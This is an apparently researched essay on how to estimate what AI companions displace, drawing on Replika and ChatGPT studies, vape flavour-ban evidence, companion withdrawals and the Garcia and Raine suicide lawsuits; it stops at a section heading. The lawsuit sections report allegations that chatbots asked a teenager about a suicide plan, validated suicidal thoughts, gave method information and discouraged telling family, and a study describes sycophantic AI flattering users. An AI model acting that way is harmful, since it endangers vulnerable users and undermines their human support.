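Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, tried to estimate how Replika users would have fared without it by comparing them with other people. They collected the Reddit posts of 1,984 people who had written about "my Replika" or "my Rep", from the year before and the year after each person's first post in a Replika forum. They matched these people with three groups of Reddit users with similar earlier activity and language. One group posted about ChatGPT and its competitors, another about voice assistants such as Alexa, and the third about neither. They then used software to estimate the share of each person's posts that expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts.

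The study used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change among Replika users. For example, if the share of lonely posts rose from 2% to 3% among Replika users and from 2% to 2.4% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 0.6 percentage points. The actual estimates were 0.4 to 0.6 points for loneliness, depending on the comparison group, and 0.6 to 1.4 points for suicidal thoughts.

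In the paper's figures, the loneliness in Replika users' posts barely changed while it fell in all three comparison groups, so these estimates do not mean that Replika users became much lonelier. Yuan and colleagues infer that loneliness would have fallen among Replika users too if they had never tried the app, and they may be right. But matching can produce the same result by itself. To match a Replika user who often writes about loneliness, the researchers may have had to pick an ordinary Reddit user who had just had an unusually lonely year. The ordinary user will probably be back to normal the following year, whereas the Replika user may have been lonely for a decade.

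The dates are also doubtful, because a person's first post in a Replika forum may come months after they first used the app. Joining a forum where people discuss their loneliness could also encourage anyone to write about their own. The researchers identified users from posts that began in January 2023, a month before Replika removed erotic conversations and upset many customers.

Yuan and colleagues also interviewed 18 users of various companions. Many had started using them out of curiosity, often while lonely, working remotely or unable to get other support. One participant, whose partner had died, modeled a Character.ai persona on a celebrity because the celebrity resembled the partner. Comparing that participant with a matched Reddit user cannot show what the participant would have done without the companion.

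### Two weeks without AI

Random assignment removes the need to find similar people to compare. In Zhao and colleagues' deactivation experiment, 306 regular ChatGPT users went without AI assistants for 14 days, and a control group of 319 went without for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages from any device. The researchers had the control group give up AI for a day, rather than not at all, so that both groups would have similar expectations and fewer people would drop out.

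The table gives the difference between the groups in how much each outcome changed from its starting level.

| Outcome | Difference in the two-week group, in standard deviations | Could it be chance? |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.10 | unlikely |
| In-person interactions | +0.18 | unlikely |
| Feeling of social support | +0.10 | unlikely |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | possibly |
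| Daily time spent socialising | +0.13 | possibly |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | easily |

The gap in time spent socialising grew over the fortnight, which suggests that people needed a while to fill the space.

Most of these people lost help with tasks, and some got it from other people instead, asking relatives for recipes or trying out ideas on colleagues. When the researchers asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, 42% of the answers described an improvement, 42% little or no change and 9% a mixed or worse result. About 8% explicitly mentioned going to people for something they would have asked an AI. Another 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions.

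This is the best evidence so far that AI displaces human contact, because the participants chose what to do with the time. But it falls well short of measuring what companions displace. Someone who gives up ChatGPT for work emails may ask a colleague for help, but someone who gives up a Replika partner needs a different kind of replacement and may not find one in two weeks. The trial also took away nearly every AI assistant at once, whereas a person who loses a companion app can usually open another.

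Two other results do not fit the idea that each hour with AI simply replaces an hour with people. The benefit of stopping did not depend on how much time people had spent using ChatGPT each day, although the heaviest users had the most time to regain. People who had held their accounts for longer did benefit more, which Zhao and colleagues suggest is because AI had become a deeper part of their routines. Two weeks after the trial, the people who had given up AI for a fortnight were still less lonely than the control group, although the records that some of them shared showed no significant difference in ChatGPT use. They may have kept up the friendships they had renewed. They may also have answered the loneliness questions more cheerfully because they had completed a challenge.

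The participants knew which group they were in, and those in the two-week group earned an $80 bonus for complying, compared with $5.71 in the control group. Not surprisingly, 86% of the two-week group finished the final survey but only 74% of the control group did. If the control participants who dropped out were busier with friends, those who remained would be lonelier, which would make giving up AI look better. Zhao and colleagues reweighted their data to allow for dropout and got similar results, but reweighting can correct only for characteristics they measured. Nearly a fifth of those who finished in the two-week group also broke the rules at some point, which would tend to make the effect look smaller.

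### What the Facebook and Instagram trials add

Zhao and colleagues borrowed their design from trials in which the economist Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to deactivate social media. Those trials are relevant because social media is one of the things a companion may replace. In the first, people spent four weeks off Facebook before the 2018 American elections. They saw more of friends and family, watched more television alone, and reported wellbeing about 0.09 standard deviations higher than the control group did. In a much larger pair of trials before the 2020 election, people gave up Facebook or Instagram for either one week or six. The longer break improved emotional state by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram.

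A company that says its users would otherwise be scrolling is claiming that its companion spares them the harm of scrolling. Judging by these trials, that benefit is small. If a companion replaced all the time users spent on Instagram, and was exactly as good for them as whatever people do when they give Instagram up, the average gain would be 0.04 standard deviations. The gain might be larger for teenagers or for newer video feeds, since the trials covered adults on two platforms during election campaigns.

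The trials cannot rank a companion against Instagram, because each compares a product with whatever its own users did without it. Zhao's trial found no significant effect on mood from giving up AI, but Zhao and colleagues chose a sample large enough to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, five times the effect of leaving Facebook. They could easily have missed an effect as small as Facebook's, so their result does not show that giving up AI does less for people's mood than giving up Facebook.

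### When use changes the alternatives

All of these comparisons become harder if using a companion changes the value of the alternatives. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested whether flattery from a chatbot makes dealing with other people seem harder. In one experiment, 592 people described a personal problem and named the friend, partner or relative they would normally take it to. They then discussed the problem with either a sycophantic AI or a neutral one, which presented several points of view without agreeing or disagreeing.

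Afterwards, people who had talked to the sycophantic AI expected to need more effort to make their confidant understand them (by 0.18 standard deviations). They were also more likely to feel that they had already talked about the problem enough (by 0.26 standard deviations). Displacement could plausibly begin with this feeling, because the user may see no need to call the confidant.

A longer experiment divided 1,364 people into four groups for three weeks. Three groups had 12 conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, and the fourth had none. People with the sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for those with the neutral AI. They spent as much time with other people as the neutral group did, and felt no less understood by them. But they felt almost as well understood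 by the AI as by other people, with a gap of 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

The drop in satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues report it only relative to the neutral AI. It is therefore evidence about chatbot design, and does not show that people with a sycophantic AI were less satisfied than they would have been with no AI. The researchers also picked topics on which the user was considering something unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so flattery had more chance to do damage than in ordinary chat. Still, most users may choose the sycophantic AI if they can. When 500 people tried all three kinds of AI without labels, 55% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

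If the effect is real and grows over time, measuring the alternatives after people have started using a companion will understate the companion's harm. In the earlier invented example, an evening with the companion is 2 points worse than an evening with a friend. Suppose that after a year of use, evenings with the friend have become 1 point less enjoyable. A researcher who compares the two evenings then will find the companion only 1 point worse. The real loss is 2 points for every evening with the companion, plus 1 point for every evening the user still spends with the friend.

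People's reasons for using a chatbot can change too. Among the Character.AI users in Zhang's study, those who initially used it more intensively used it more for companionship a year later, even after adjustment for their initial use for companionship. A person's chatbot use might displace video games in the first month and time with a friend in the twelfth.

Chatbots can also make human contact easier. The Association for Psychological Science describes an experiment in which Dunn and colleagues asked people to think of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half prepared for it with an AI, and the others talked to the AI about something unrelated. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The AI's supportiveness did not spoil the real conversation, even when that conversation went differently from the rehearsal.

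Zhang and colleagues point out that when someone turns to a companion, the people around them also lose company and support. Experiments that assign individuals at random cannot measure this loss, because it falls on people outside the experiment. In Zhao's trial, participants gave up AI while their friends and colleagues kept it. If a whole circle of friends had given it up, each might have found the others more willing to talk, or busier answering other people's questions. To find out, researchers would have to assign whole groups, such as student halls of residence, to use companions or go without, and measure loneliness among all residents, including those who never used one.

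## What users did when vapes or companions were restricted

In the paid abstinence trials, people volunteered to give up a technology. Laws and company decisions also take products away from people who would never volunteer, including the most attached users. Restricting one product raises use of another if the two are substitutes, and lowers use of both if people tend to use them together. The size of the change also helps estimate how many users would turn to each alternative. If a ban leads 100 people to stop vaping, and 60 more people smoke than would have without it, smoking was the alternative for roughly 60 of the 100.

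### State bans on flavoured vapes

Seven American states and hundreds of localities restrict the sale of e-cigarettes in flavours such as fruit but still allow the sale of ordinary cigarettes. In *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use*, Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre (2024) analysed survey answers from 376,963 people aged 18 to 29, collected between 2016 and 2023. Their preferred estimates come from the 31 states that asked about vaping every time. State restrictions reduced daily vaping by 3.6 percentage points and raised daily smoking by 2.2 points, or about three extra daily smokers for every five fewer daily vapers. When the researchers weighted the sample to match each state's population, the ratio was more than four for every five.

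Like the study of Replika users on Reddit, this one used difference-in-differences. It compared the change in states with a ban to the change in states without one. Smoking was falling everywhere, so "more smoking" in these studies means that it fell less.

The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that smoking would have changed by the same amount in both groups of states without the ban. Researchers check whether smoking followed similar trends in both groups beforehand, although that can't prove the trends would have stayed similar. Friedman's data passed this check, and the team adjusted for tobacco taxes, cannabis laws, the pandemic and other things that changed at different times in different states.

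Whether such a ban does more good than harm depends on how harmful vaping is relative to smoking. If daily smoking has a harm of 1 and daily vaping a harm of *r*, the 3.6-point fall in vaping prevents 3.6 × *r* of harm and the 2.2-point rise in smoking adds 2.2, so the ban breaks even when *r* is 61%. In a survey of experts that Friedman and colleagues cite, the average estimate of *r* was 37% and the median was 25%. Both are far above Public Health England's 5% but below 61%, which implies that the bans did net harm in this age group. However, with the smallest plausible rise in smoking (1.0 points) and the largest plausible fall in vaping (5.0 points), the break-even point drops to 20%, below both survey figures, so the bans might have done net good.

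A more serious doubt is whether smoking would have followed parallel trends in states with and without flavor bans if no bans had passed. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), a different team from the one that studied sycophancy, compared six states that had bans with the rest in *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults*. Among 18- to 24-year-olds, smoking fell from 6.7% in 2019 to 3.8% in 2023 in the ban states, and from 12.1% to 6.3% elsewhere. The team estimated that the bans had raised smoking by 3.2 points. Taken literally, this means that only 0.6% of young adults in the ban states would have been smoking in 2023 without the bans, which is hard to believe.

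In proportional terms, smoking fell by 43% in the ban states and 48% elsewhere. If it would have fallen by 48% in both without the bans, the bans raised smoking by only about 0.3 percentage points. Cheng and colleagues suggest that smoking in the ban states may have been nearing a floor. Friedman's analysis also assumes that smoking would have fallen by equal percentage points without the bans. Its results held when the team dropped the ten states with the highest smoking rates, which partly answers the objection.

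Other details in Cheng's data fit substitution better. The extra smoking among high school students was mostly among those who vaped or used to vape, as expected if they had switched. But a ban also changes who is in these groups. If occasional vapers quit vaping, the remaining vapers will be more likely to smoke even if nobody has switched. The increase among high school students was 1.8 points in 2021 and had shrunk by 2023 to 0.6, which could be chance. Among adults aged 25 and over, the bans had no clear effect on smoking.

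The two teams disagree about Maryland, which exempted menthol and the refillable devices that many adults prefer. Friedman's team found that vaping and smoking fell there among people aged 18 to 29, and suggested that other states might copy the exemptions. Cheng's team found more smoking than expected in Maryland among high school students and 18- to 24-year-olds. Evidence from one state can't settle whether the exemptions made a difference.

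### Cigarettes sold for each pod lost

Sales records don't depend on survey answers. Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2026), in *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions’ Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*, matched state and local flavor bans to American retail sales between January 2018 and March 2023. For every 0.7-millilitre e-cigarette pod that shops did not sell because of the bans, they sold 11 to 15 more cigarettes. Sales rose for some cigarette brands popular with underage smokers. The records don't show who bought the cigarettes, so the extra sales could come from new smokers, people who went back to smoking, or people who already vaped and smoked and began smoking more.

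When states restricted flavoured e-cigarettes, many vapers switched to tobacco-flavoured ones. In Washington, New York and Rhode Island, sales of tobacco-flavoured e-cigarettes rose by an amount equal to 41% to 49% of the fall in total e-cigarette sales, according to *Evaluation of Statewide Restrictions on Flavored e-Cigarette Sales in the US*. Restricting one kind of product can therefore lead people to switch to a similar product as well as to a more distant substitute.

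The best evidence on the floor problem, that sales have less room to fall where they are already low, comes from Canada. Davis, Friedman and Pesko (2026), in *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products*, compared provinces that restricted vape flavours with provinces that did not. In the restricting provinces, monthly cigarette sales fell from 55.3 to 37.9 per person between the first and last years of the data. In the others, they fell from 64.6 to 37.2. The restricting provinces started with lower sales and ended with slightly higher ones, which a floor can't explain. After adjusting for other policies, the team estimated that the restrictions had raised cigarette sales by 9.6%. A second method, which weights provinces so that their earlier trends match, gave an estimate of 21.5%.

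The Canadian estimate also has weaknesses. Only five of the nine provinces in the main cigarette analysis had restrictions, and Davis and colleagues urge caution because trends in the provinces with and without restrictions were not entirely parallel beforehand. The estimated 29.5% fall in vaping sales could be due to chance and covers only petrol stations and convenience stores. By the team's rough calculation, each person absorbed 2.7 to 10.6 milligrams less nicotine a month from vaping and 5.5 to 11.0 milligrams more from cigarettes, which is at least compatible with people replacing one source of nicotine with the other.

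### Taxes and contrary findings

Taxes make vapes more expensive but leave them on sale. In *The Effects of E-Cigarette Taxes on E-Cigarette Prices and Tobacco Product Sales*, Cotti, Courtemanche and colleagues (2020) used American sales data from 2013 to 2019. They found that shops passed on 91% of the tax to customers, and that each 1% rise in price cut e-cigarette sales by about 2.3%. They also estimated that a higher price for either e-cigarettes or cigarettes increased sales of the other, though only one of these two estimates was statistically significant.

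A tax's effect can change as the mix of users changes. In *Are E-Cigarette Taxes Losing their Bite?*, Dave, Krishna and colleagues (2025) found that a tax of one dollar per millilitre was associated with a 5.7-point fall in vaping among high school students between 2015 and 2019. With the data extended to 2023, the fall was 2.4 points. Many of the less committed vapers had already stopped, and those who remained were more dependent on nicotine and more inclined to take risks. But the rise in smoking caused by the tax stayed about the same or grew slightly. If the tax raised smoking by one point in both cases, for example, it would add about 18 smokers for every 100 fewer vapers in the data to 2019, and about 42 in the data to 2023.

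Bans and taxes give only limited evidence of what users as a whole would otherwise do, because they show what people do instead only if they stop, and those people may have very different alternatives from those who carry on. A mild restriction on AI companions would likewise mostly show what casual users do instead.

Some studies find no switch to cigarettes. UC San Diego describes an April 2026 study of 2.8 million Californian school students, which used difference-in-differences to compare places with and without local bans on flavoured tobacco. The bans were associated with less vaping, especially after four years, and made no meaningful difference to smoking. However, few Californian teenagers smoke, and some of the bans may have removed flavoured alternatives to vapes as well. *The Impact of New Jersey's 2020 E-cigarette Flavor Ban* found that cigarette sales rose only briefly after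 the ban. A 2022 review, *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions on flavoured electronic nicotine delivery*, found two studies in which cigarette sales rose after restrictions and one in which they fell.

The studies that favour substitution are also less independent than their number suggests. The economist Michael Pesko co-wrote Cotti's study, the Canadian study and both of Friedman's. Joseph Sabia, one of Dave's co-authors, has had support through a grant from Global Action to End Smoking, which the tobacco company Philip Morris International used to fund. Cheng's team reached a similar conclusion independently, so shared authorship does not explain the whole pattern. Some young people probably smoke because of flavour bans, but the estimate of three extra smokers for every five fewer vapers is likely too high if smoking falls in proportion to its starting level.

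### What happened when companions changed or disappeared

Tobacco researchers can look up cigarette sales after a ban on vapes. There is no equivalent record of how much time people spend with friends or alone after losing an AI companion, and companies rarely publish what their former users do next. Most of the evidence about what users do after AI companions are withdrawn comes from their online posts.

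In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere, and companions that had returned sexual advances now changed the subject. In late March, it let people who had joined before February restore the old version.

In *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues analysed 12,793 posts from Replika forums on Reddit in January and February. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to 141, while positive ones rose from 24 to 60. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 (0.13% of posts) to 63 (0.65%), and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321. Negative posts showed no similar jump in the same weeks of 2022, so the season can't explain the rise.

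These figures are good evidence that the change upset many people. They are much weaker evidence about the average user, because people who didn't mind or quietly left had less reason to post. Some users looked for ways around the filter, but the posts don't measure how many switched to another app or spent the time with people instead.

The companion app Soulmate shut down in September 2023, and Jaime Banks, a communication researcher, studied users' reactions in 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) summarises the results. Some users saw the loss as the deletion of a piece of software, while others saw it as the loss or death of a person, either metaphorically or literally. Someone who has lost a piece of software may simply install another, while someone who is mourning may not want a replacement. But users' descriptions of the loss don't show what share of them did either.

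In October 2025, after lawsuits over harm to teenagers, Character.AI announced it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It first limited them to two hours of chat a day, then removed it in late November, but kept other features such as making stories and videos with its characters. Some teenagers complained on Reddit, while others were relieved that the company had made the decision for them. The company said under-18s made up less than a tenth of its users. It does not appear to have published figures on how many of them left, claimed to be adults or moved to another chatbot.

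OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025, when it launched GPT-5, and restored it for paying users after protests. It retired the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. Users lost less than they did when Soulmate closed, because they kept their accounts and could talk to a newer model straight away.

Many GPT-4o users did not regard the newer model as a substitute. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) notes that users called GPT-4o's successors cold and robotic. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), one user thought that their companion, Rui, could not exist on any other model. A Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described crying all morning.

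Wu collected 61,846 posts on X with the hashtag #keep4o, written by 6,270 accounts between August 2025 and March 2026. Among the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 28% argued that there was no equivalent alternative. Only 2.3% of the posts clear enough to classify were mainly about alternatives, such as moving to another company's model or using an older version through OpenAI's developer service.

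The 2.3% doesn't measure how many users switched. People who used the hashtag were campaigning to keep GPT-4o, and a campaigner may write many posts about the campaign and none about the app they now use. Users who were happy with another model had little reason to join in. When OpenAI announced the retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But by then free users could not choose it and the company had made a newer model the default, so this figure is weak evidence of how easily the most attached users could replace it.

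### Grief and lasting harm

Users' distress at losing a companion does not show that the companion had been good for them. Smokers who quit often feel worse for several weeks, even though smoking was bad for them. A companion's net effect depends on how its users would have fared if they had never had one, and a person who has just lost a companion is in a different position.

In an invented example, two companions have opposite effects on wellbeing, which is scored out of 10:

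| | If they had never used it | While using it | Just after losing it | A year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful companion | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Harmful companion | 7 | 6 | 4 | 7 |

Users of either companion drop from 6 to 4 when the company withdraws the product, so a researcher who looks only at the weeks around the withdrawal can't tell which companion was helping. A year later, the first group is worse off than it was with the companion, and the second is better off. A third possibility is that the loss itself does lasting damage and people never return to the level they would otherwise have had.

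None of the studies of withdrawal follows the same users long enough to distinguish these cases. The Replika posts stop at the end of February 2023, a few weeks before the company restored erotic role-play for existing users. The posts in Wu's study continue for about six weeks after GPT-4o's retirement. There were fewer of them by the end, but people may post less because they have recovered, found a replacement or given up hope.

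Distress at losing a companion is still a harm, even if it passes, and companies can influence how bad it is. In an experiment by De Freitas and colleagues, 320 users of AI companions imagined an update to their app. Among those who imagined that the update had made their companion cold, the average mourning score was 51, compared with 39 if they could go back to the old version. Imagined grief may differ from real grief, but if the result holds up, it is a reason to warn users and let them restore an old version, whether or not the companion was good for them.

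### Age limits and Australia's social media ban

Most laws on AI companions so far change how the products behave but leave them available. New York's law, in effect since November 2025, requires companies to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, in effect since January 2026, has similar rules. For users a company knows to be minors, it also requires a reminder every three hours to take a break and measures to prevent sexual content. The GUARD Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in October 2025, would bar minors from AI companions and require companies to check users' ages.

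A rule about reminders is unlikely to reveal much about substitution unless it reduces companion use. Even a ban may do little if teenagers can get around it. People under 21 can't legally buy any e-cigarette in the United States. A study described in *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* found that flavour bans roughly halved the rate at which 18- to 24-year-olds took up vaping but had no significant effect on 12- to 17-year-olds. This is probably because the younger group was already buying illegally. Entering a false date of birth on a companion app is even easier.

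Australia has restricted social media, one of the alternatives to AI companions. Since 10 December 2025, platforms such as Instagram, TikTok and YouTube have had to take reasonable steps to prevent Australians under 16 from holding accounts. By mid-January, they had removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. The ban does not cover AI companions. Companion use among Australians under 16 should have risen if teenagers treat companions as a substitute for social media, but it might have fallen if they mainly discover companions there.

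Nobody appears to have published data on how many teenagers moved from social media to companions after Australia's ban, or from companions to social media after Character.AI ended open-ended chat for minors. Chatbot use was already rising, so an increase among Australian teenagers since last year would not show that the ban caused it. Researchers could compare the change among 14- and 15-year-olds with the change among 16- and 17-year-olds, who kept their accounts, and then subtract the same difference in New Zealand. This would account for the growth of chatbots and for the southern summer holidays, which began around the same time as the ban. The clearest period for the comparison is short, because Australian codes on age-restricted material began to apply to companion chatbots in March 2026. Older teenagers might also change their habits when their younger friends leave Instagram, which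 would make the comparison less reliable.

### A study using staggered laws

If American states bar minors from companions at different times, researchers could use the same method as the studies of flavour bans. They would recruit teenagers before any law took effect, then record their wellbeing and how much time they spent on companions, other chatbots and social media, with friends, and alone. As each state's law took effect, they would compare the changes among its teenagers with those among teenagers in states where no ban was yet in force.

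Researchers would first check whether companion use fell at all. If it did, the changes in other activities would show what replaced it. Suppose the average user spends 60 fewer minutes a week with a companion, 25 more on other chatbots, 20 more on social media, 5 more with friends and 10 more asleep. These numbers would be the first direct estimate of what replaces companion use, at least for teenagers who obey the law. The researchers would have to keep measuring for a year or more to avoid mistaking the distress of withdrawal for the effect of living without a companion.

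A general survey of teenagers would probably miss any effect on wellbeing. If a law reduced companion use from 10% of teenagers to 5%, and those who stopped became 0.2 standard deviations happier, average happiness among all teenagers would rise by only 0.01 standard deviations. The study would therefore need to recruit many regular users, including some who would rather not tell a researcher or their parents about an AI partner.

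Companies could also spoil the comparison by applying one state's rule everywhere. Replika changed its app worldwide after an order from Italy, and if a company did the same after the first state ban, teenagers in the other states would lose the product too. Researchers could then compare users on either side of the age limit, such as Character.AI users who are nearly 18 and those who have just turned 18 and can chat freely. The two groups should be much alike apart from other things that change at 18, such as finishing school or leaving home. Researchers could check for those changes by looking at people the same age who had never used a companion.

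## Lawsuits over suicides and the other sources users had

A court has to decide what would have happened to one person, whereas researchers studying flavour bans can report an average. In the lawsuits over suicides, that person was often in danger for several reasons, and the company can argue that the death would have happened even without its product.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies (the company behind Character.AI), its two founders, and Google in a Florida federal court in October 2024. According to her complaint, her son Sewell Setzer started using the app in spring 2023, grew attached to chatbots that played characters from a television series, and withdrew from his family and sports team. His parents took him to a therapist late that year. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* recounts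 the allegation that one chatbot used sexually suggestive language and asked whether "he had a plan" for suicide. Setzer died in February 2024.

Crisis counsellors also ask about suicide plans, to judge how urgent the danger is. They can then stay on the line and send help, whereas the chatbot, according to the complaint, stayed in character and alerted nobody.

The developers' main defence concerned free speech, so the court never had to consider what Setzer would have done without the app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the wrongful-death claim and several others proceed but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). Calvert's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (2026) notes that she was not prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech at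 that early stage.

In January 2026 the defendants agreed to settle this case and four others, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or reopen the case (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The parties agreed to settle before any jury had heard evidence on whether the app caused the death.

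### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after the death of their 16-year-old son Adam. Their *Complaint* (2025) includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death. Adam had used ChatGPT first for homework and later to talk about his mental health, according to Fortune (2025).

The Raines allege that GPT-4o, the model Adam was using, validated his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and "actively worked to displace" his ties to his family. When he considered leaving a sign of his intentions for his family to find, it allegedly urged him not to. By their count, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, about six times as often as Adam did, and OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. Their *First Amended Complaint*, filed in October 2025,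 alleges that OpenAI once instructed its models to refuse to discuss suicide and later instructed them to keep such conversations going. If that is right, the safer design was OpenAI's earlier policy.

OpenAI's answer, filed in November 2025, relies on Adam's messages. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that he had told ChatGPT he had shown significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that he also wrote that he had repeatedly reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him. OpenAI says ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. In a passage quoted by Futurism, the company argues that, to the extent that anything "caused" the death, his misuse of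 the product did so "in whole or in part".

With these points, OpenAI is arguing that Adam was already in danger without ChatGPT, and that the people he might have talked to instead had not responded. His parents argue that ChatGPT pushed those people away. The order of events matters here, as it did in the survey of Character.AI users, but the Raine court has dated transcripts, which the survey researchers did not. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal and complained in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the family had quoted selectively from them.

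The figure of 100 referrals helps OpenAI less than it might seem to, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line in one message and undermine that advice in the next. Both sides' counts could therefore be accurate.

No jury has heard the case. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined it with 11 others into one coordinated proceeding and paused them all until a judge was assigned. OpenAI supported the move and the Raines opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August the judge approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). Four more private suits followed on 14 October.

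Eight states sued OpenAI the same day. Their main charge, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), is that the company made unfounded claims about safety. Proving this means comparing the product with what the company promised, which is much easier to establish than what a particular teenager would have done without the product.

### But-for causes and substantial factors

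*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a law journal article, predicts that the negligence and wrongful-death claims will depend on causation. The usual test in American injury law is but-for causation, which requires the plaintiff to show a likelihood of more than 50% that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's conduct.

A death can have several but-for causes. If a person would have survived with either a safer chatbot or a more attentive doctor, both failures caused the death. Listing other risk factors is therefore not a complete defence. In a New York Times report republished by the Oman Observer, Jonathan Singer, an expert in suicide prevention, said that the reason for a suicide is "rarely one thing". According to the report, Adam was taking medication and had become more isolated while studying online.

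California, where the Raines sued, uses the substantial-factor test. Under its standard jury instruction, a substantial factor is one that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and it must be more than remote or trivial. The instruction normally adds that conduct is not a substantial factor if the same harm would have occurred without it, so most cases still require an answer to the but-for question.

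The but-for and substantial-factor tests give different results when two causes operate at once and either would have been enough to cause the harm. In the textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house. Neither is a but-for cause, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway, but both are causes under the substantial-factor test. Unlike the second fire, a forum that the user never opened played no part in the harm. Any claim about what would have happened if the user had gone there is a guess, which the company would have to make plausible by showing, for example, that the user had gone to such forums before.

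Courts ask about the death that actually occurred, so a company does not escape liability by showing that the user might have died by suicide some years later, though a shorter life expectancy could reduce the damages. Many suicidal crises also pass, so someone who was determined to die on a given night would not necessarily have died soon anyway. *Where are they now?* (Seiden, 1978) traced 515 people who were stopped from attempting suicide at a site in San Francisco. Decades later, about 94% were still alive or had died of natural causes.

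The tests also don't specify what to remove when imagining what would otherwise have happened. A defective design claim requires that the defect caused the harm, so the comparison is with the same chatbot without the defect. OpenAI's point about Adam's history is weaker under this comparison, because he would have had the same history if he had used a safer ChatGPT. The Raines need to show that he would probably have lived if the chatbot had, for example, ended those conversations or encouraged him to let his family find out.

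Requiring a probability above 50% can give strange results. The table shows a hypothetical group of 100,000 at-risk users, 10 of whom would die within a year if the chatbot did not exist.

| Effect of the chatbot | Deaths with the chatbot | Deaths it caused | Chance that it caused a given death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes 5 deaths, prevents none | 15 | 5 | 33% |
| Causes 15 deaths, prevents none | 25 | 15 | 60% |
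| Causes 5 deaths, prevents 8 | 7 | 5 | 71% |

If these odds were the only evidence, all 15 families in the first row would lose, although the chatbot caused five of the deaths. In the second row, all 25 would win, including the 10 whose relatives would have died anyway. In the third, the chatbot reduces deaths overall but probably caused any given death that still occurred. A researcher comparing death rates would see only the fall from 10 to 7 and could not detect the five deaths the chatbot caused. Transcripts can make the odds in an individual case very different from these, which is why the lawyers are fighting over the transcripts.

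Even a plaintiff who proves but-for causation may lose, because courts have traditionally treated suicide as an independent act for which others are not legally responsible. Courts make exceptions, for instance when the defendant had a duty to protect the person. A company that avoids liability under this rule may still be morally at fault.

### The missing baseline in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in force since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Tappin pointed out that the Act does not define "otherwise".

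The choice of baseline could decide a case. Suppose a chatbot flatters a suicidal user into cutting off a friend. If "otherwise" means without any AI, the company can argue that the user was already withdrawing and would have dropped the friend anyway. If it means with the same chatbot minus the flattery, the regulator need only show that the flattery caused the break. The second reading fits the text better because the article ties the decision to the manipulative technique, and the rest of the chatbot may be lawful.

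A separate paragraph of the same article bans systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation. It requires that the system distort behaviour and be likely to cause serious harm, but doesn't mention what the person would otherwise have decided. "Distortion" still implies a comparison with undistorted behaviour, but a regulator acting on behalf of teenagers would have less to prove. Neither paragraph requires a death, since likely harm is enough.

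### What the share of suicidal users can tell us

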